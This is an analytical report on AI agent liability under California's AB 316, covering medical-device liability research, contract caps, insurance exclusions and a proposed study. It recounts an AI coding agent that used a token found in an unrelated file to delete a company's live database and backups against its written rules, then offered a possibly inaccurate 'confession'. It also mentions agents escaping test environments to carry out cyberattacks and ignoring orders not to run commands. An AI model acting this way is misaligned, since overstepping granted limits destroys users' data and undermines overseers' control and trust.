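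*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in an implant's design or production, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from avoided injuries.

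The main alternative explanation is that the scandals made patients wary of all implants. Galasso and Luo checked this by comparing American firms with foreign ones, which sold to similar patients but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The American firms' patents fell significantly more than the foreign firms' did.

The researchers say the same thing could happen in AI, because large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to small firms that might go bankrupt. A developer could respond to liability by refusing to let startups use its model for medicine or finance. It would probably be slower to withdraw than DuPont, because implants were a tiny market for DuPont, while a developer that sells AI agents can't avoid the risk without giving up much of its business.

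The case for an exemption is also weaker for model developers than for DuPont, which supplied a raw material and did not design the implants. A model's training largely determines what an agent does, so the implant study supports protecting suppliers of chips or storage more than suppliers of the model.

Lawsuits against the product's manufacturer had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, a sued firm became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Its rivals' applications in that category fell less, and applications in other categories were unaffected. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended.

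Devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were also less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and the firms filed more safety-related patents. These results are the clearest evidence that liability can improve a complicated product.

A troubled product might cause both the lawsuits and the delay, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. To address this, Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded devices from many state-law claims if they had passed the strictest federal review. The ruling reduced litigation over those devices for reasons unrelated to defects, and lawsuits were still linked to fewer new products.

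The medical device lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, while AI companies replace their models within months. By the time a court ruled on an agent, its developer would have replaced it several times, and lessons from the case might no longer apply to the current version. Developers also couldn't wait years before releasing a new model. Lawsuits would therefore probably delay AI products less than medical devices, but companies would also learn less from them about how to make the next model safe. Liability would have to influence companies mainly through what they expect before any court rules.

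Holding a product's users liable can also encourage safer designs. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, apparently because doctors had less reason to want devices that prevent injuries. By the same reasoning, an accounting firm that can't blame its AI agent should be willing to pay more for one with a trash folder. This depends on customers being able to tell which agents are safer. They can easily check for a trash folder, but it is hard to tell how likely a model is to ignore instructions.

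Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration published most reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions, but it collected reports for about 100 types of device in a database it did not disclose. Galasso and Luo also found that the availability of public reports substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. People harmed by AI agents have no comparable public record where they can find others with the same complaint. A law that removes a defense matters only after someone sues, so AI developers may feel less pressure from AB 316 than device makers would from a similar rule.

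## What AI companies, their customers and insurers have done so far

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The incident closely resembles the hypothetical case of the deleted invoices. PocketOS and its cloud provider both published accounts, which show who changed what afterwards.

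### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and when customers arrived to pick up their cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

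PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, the agent produced a "confession" that listed the rules it had broken. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong. One of the listed rules prohibits only destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so read literally it doesn't cover deleting a cloud volume.

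*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay on the case, distinguishes the agent's instructions from its access. The agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access it had. A written rule only makes an agent less likely to attempt a deletion, while an access token without deletion rights makes the attempt fail.

| Company | What it controlled | Change described afterwards |
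|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model's developer | How reliably the model follows rules | None |
| Cursor, the agent's developer | Built-in instructions, approval prompts, blocks on destructive commands | None |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Which files the agent could read, where the token was, whether to keep backups elsewhere | None to the agent's access |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What each token could do, whether a deletion was reversible, where backups were | A 48-hour delay before deletions become final |

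Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because the narrower tokens mostly limit which projects a token can reach, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do within them.

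Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). It then extended the 48-hour delay to software commands and to the backups. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) gives the agent's deletion as the reason for the change.

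Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, since Crane had announced that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. But Crane's post had also drawn more than 6.8 million views within days. On Railway's support forum, a customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company planned to fix the problem, and another customer wanted tokens with narrower permissions. Railway's chief executive said the improvements were already in development.

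An earlier loss suggests that publicity mattered more to Railway than the risk of having to pay. On April 13, another customer lost a volume to the same kind of command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway therefore knew about the gap, but changed the command only after a similar loss became famous. However, the customer in that later case was also the one talking to lawyers.

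AB 316 is an unlikely cause, because Railway did not develop, modify or use Cursor's agent, so the law doesn't restrict its defenses in a case like this. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI," and the company could make the same argument if a rental company sued it in California. The ban would apply to Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS, but none of the accounts describes a change by any of them.

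Railway's fix also protects only data stored with Railway. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted the files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. When an agent works on someone's own computer, no cloud provider can add the delay, so the agent's developer or the user has to.

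### Who pays under the contract

AB 316 limits what a company can argue in court, but a contract can still determine which company pays. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google capped most damages at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The terms generally left customers to judge whether the AI's output suited their purpose. All three companies also offered indemnities, mainly for claims that their services or the output infringed someone's intellectual property.

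Liability probably produced those indemnities. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced or extended them in late 2023, when copyright suits against AI companies were multiplying and business customers feared being sued next. If developers made a similar promise to cover an agent's unwanted actions, that would be good evidence that they expected to pay for such actions and thought they could control them. The standard terms contained no such promise, so a customer in PocketOS's position would have had to negotiate one.

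Suppose the accounting firm pays $12,000 a year for its agent, and the client spends $90,000 reconstructing the invoices. If the client sues the firm and wins, the firm can try to recover the money from the developer, but the cap limits the recovery to $12,000. The firm loses the other $78,000. AB 316 doesn't help the firm, because the developer is relying on the contract and not on the agent's autonomy.

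The client never agreed to the cap, so it can sue the developer for the full $90,000. But if the firm agreed to cover claims against the developer arising from the firm's use of the agent, the developer can recover the money from the firm and loses only what the firm can't pay. Contracts can thus pass most of the cost of barring the defense to customers without reducing the victim's rights.

In 2025 the California Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract can't cap damages for willful injury. Developers seldom intend their agents' mistakes, so most caps on their liability would still be enforceable.

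A small customer can rarely renegotiate standard terms, but a large bank might get a higher liability cap or a right to inspect test results. Such negotiated contracts would be better evidence than the standard terms of whether AB 316 changed anything, but companies rarely publish them.

The companies will often disagree about the cause as well. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a likely dispute in which the customer blames the developer, and the developer answers that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. AB 316 still allows these arguments, so each company has a reason to record who granted which permission, even if neither is worried about the autonomy defense.

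### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

A company that can't pass a loss on by contract may want to insure against it. In January 2026, the month AB 316 took effect, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, describes the broadest one in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That exclusion removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.

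Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses," including text and code. This definition doesn't depend on autonomy, so it covers a tool that drafts letters for a person to approve as well as an agent that works unsupervised. An insurer that uses the exclusion therefore doesn't reward a company for supervising its AI.

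Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The standards body's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies. Insurers can choose whether to add an AI exclusion, so 82% isn't the share of policies that have one. But the law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who address AI expressly are more likely to exclude it than to cover it.

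These exclusions make little difference for the deleted invoices. Standard general liability policies already exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so the accounting firm probably had no coverage for the deletion anyway. The exclusions matter more for a developer facing a suit like Megan Garcia's, which involves bodily injury, or for a business whose AI defames a competitor.

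The accounting firm would look to its cyber policy or to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical work. Insurers have been less drastic with these policies. An August Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Life Insurance International, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that QBE and Beazley have drafted tighter limits for some AI claims. The two reports are compatible, because an insurer can tighten such limits while still covering ordinary data breaches. QBE's example is a lower payout limit when criminals hijack a company's language model to avoid usage charges.

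An AI agent's autonomy can matter more to a cyber insurer than to a court. Most cyber policies pay for losses from a security event, such as unauthorized access, but an agent that misuses access its owner gave it may cause a loss without any such event. Carrier Management describes an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws, but which exploits one instead and exposes sensitive data. No outside hacker is involved, and the agent's initial access may have been authorized. A Verisk executive told Reuters that when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat it as a non-cyber event.

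A deployer in California could therefore have to compensate a victim without help from its insurer. AB 316 bars it from arguing that the agent acted on its own, and the insurer may refuse to pay because nobody broke in. However, *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that coverage is unlikely to depend simply on whether an autonomous system was involved, and that a cyber policy may still respond if the result is a recognized event, such as a data breach or a network interruption. Other losses may fit errors-and-omissions or crime insurance. Small businesses, however, often have only one or two kinds of policy.

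### New coverage, and what insurers ask about agents

Munich Re and several startups, including Armilla and Corgi, sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Insurance encourages precautions only if careful companies pay less, and these ranges are too wide to show whether they do.

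Many current premiums may not reflect precautions with AI. Rosanes cites an estimate from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude them. The paper describes this exposure as largely unpriced. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance and certification for agents, so it benefits if people believe ordinary policies are inadequate. But Carrier Management also reports that insurers have few past claims on which to base prices.

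What insurers say they want to know is sensible. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* lists three things that insurers are watching, according to the analytics firm CyberCube:

- whether agents have only the access they need;
- whether a safeguard comes before high-impact actions such as deleting data;
- whether the company can see what its agents do and respond to abnormal behavior.

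PocketOS would have done badly on the first two. It might have done better on the questionnaire in *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, which suggests asking whether a company has documented rules that prohibit certain actions by autonomous systems. PocketOS had written rules, but they didn't protect its database. The questionnaire also includes a question about access controls, which is more useful. An insurer that weighted the two answers equally would give too much credit for written rules.

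Insurers may also ask about a precaution without requiring it. Chubb describes AI governance as "central to insurability," and Browne Jacobson warns that companies with poor oversight may face exclusions or much higher premiums. Neither statement shows that insurers generally refuse to cover companies that lack logs, tests or permission limits, or that they check companies' answers. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (December 2025) cited an industry report that insurers were still testing their procedures for examining AI risks.

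AIUC comes closest to making safety a condition of coverage. Fortune (2025) describes its plan to combine insurance with audits against its own safety standard, AIUC-1. An audit can find an access token with excessive permissions that a questionnaire would miss. But AIUC's business, like AB 316, depends on customers who expect to pay for their agents' mistakes. AIUC was already operating in July 2025, before the legislature passed AB 316, so general negligence law and contracts had evidently created some demand by then.

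### Safeguards that came before the ban

Companies that build agents have adopted many of the precautions that liability is supposed to encourage, but they adopted most of them before AB 316. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it was worried about misuse. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. By July 2025, METR had evaluated both companies' models before release, according to Fortune. AB 316 can't have caused these practices, though the ordinary risk of being sued for negligence may have contributed to them.

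The same is true of approval prompts. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop an agent from altering or destroying live systems, and a mode in which the agent can only read until the user approves a plan. Cursor already had that mode in December 2025, when an employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its restrictions. Crane describes a case in which a user typed an order not to run anything and the agent then ran more commands. So a study that counted approval features would have credited Cursor with a safeguard that didn't work.

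Railway has an obvious commercial motive for restricting agents, because it wants people to use them to build software on its platform. Its own assistant holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. Its connection for outside agents, which it was promoting the day before the PocketOS deletion, uses short-lived tokens and lets customers choose which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. But customers who are afraid of losing their data will pay for such limits whatever defenses the law allows.

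Engineers also need logs to find faults, and businesses want them to see what they are paying an agent to do. Liability adds a reason to keep logs longer and to record who approved what. Brinsa, a consultant, predicts that companies able to reconstruct an agent's instructions and permissions will be in a much stronger position with the Federal Trade Commission. This prediction doesn't show how many companies keep such records.

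Disclosure is harder to explain by liability, because the risk of being sued should discourage it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to Carrier Management. OpenAI had little choice, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The others may have expected the facts to come out anyway, or cared more about their reputation for candor than the risk of a lawsuit.

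A public interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California state court over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If OpenAI answered that the agents acted on their own, the court would have to apply AB 316. OpenAI is more likely to argue that its precautions were reasonable, or that the nonprofit has no right to sue over an attack on someone else. Either way, the next developer whose agents escape will know that it can be sued even if the hacked company doesn't sue.

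Securities filings don't show whether liability has led companies to change their safety practices. Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about material risks, so they will mention lawsuits and investigations whether or not they have made any engineering changes. A filing would be more informative if it reported spending on monitoring, or a product the company withheld because of expected claims.

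### A study that could isolate the effect

Agents also became more capable in 2026, and several caused widely reported accidents. Companies would probably have tightened permissions that year even without AB 316. To measure the ban's effect, a researcher needs to compare companies it affected with similar ones it didn't.

Developers are a poor group to study because nearly all sell in California, leaving almost none for comparison. Some also had to comply with two other California laws that took effect the same day: SB 53, which covers the most capable models, and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. Deployers are a more promising group. Many accounting firms, for example, use similar office agents, and some have only California clients while others have none. A researcher could compare how the two groups set up the same agent before and after January 2026, including whether it may delete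 files, which actions need approval, and how long the firm keeps logs.

Suppose the share of firms that require approval for deletions rose from 60% to 72% in California and from 58% to 68% elsewhere. The increase was 12 points in California and 10 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the ban is the difference, 2 points. This assumes that the share would have changed equally in both places without the ban. The researcher could test that assumption by checking whether the two shares changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

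The researcher would need roughly 18,000 firms in each group, both before and after the ban, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. That assumes a different random sample each time; following the same firms over time would require fewer. Only a large vendor is likely to have records of that many customers' settings.

AB 316 covers AI agents but not scripts that follow fixed instructions, so researchers can also compare how each firm treats the two. If California firms restricted their AI agents more than their scripts, and firms elsewhere did not, a general improvement in computer security would be unlikely to explain the difference.

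Three timing problems would remain. The bill was public from January 2025 and became law that October, so some firms may have reacted before it took effect. Starting the comparison in 2024 would avoid this, but few firms used agents then. Texas's AI law also took effect on January 1, 2026, so the study should leave out firms that do business there. The standard insurance exclusions became available nationwide that same month, but PYMNTS reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Firms in different states may therefore have lost different amounts of coverage, and the researcher would need to see each firm's policy.

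Most of this data exists but isn't public. Vendors know their customers' permission settings, firms know where their clients are, and insurers know who has made a claim. But no one seems to have a reliable count of harmful incidents. Without one, a study could show that firms added approval prompts, but not whether such incidents became less common.

It would also help to know whether firms thought the defense had a good chance of working before it was banned. In the economic model, removing the defense changes the precautions only of firms that thought so. A survey of company lawyers in 2024 could have measured that belief. A survey now would be less reliable, because the lawyers know about AB 316 and the incidents of 2026. But a researcher could still survey lawyers in Vermont, or in another state that considers a similar ban, before its legislature votes.
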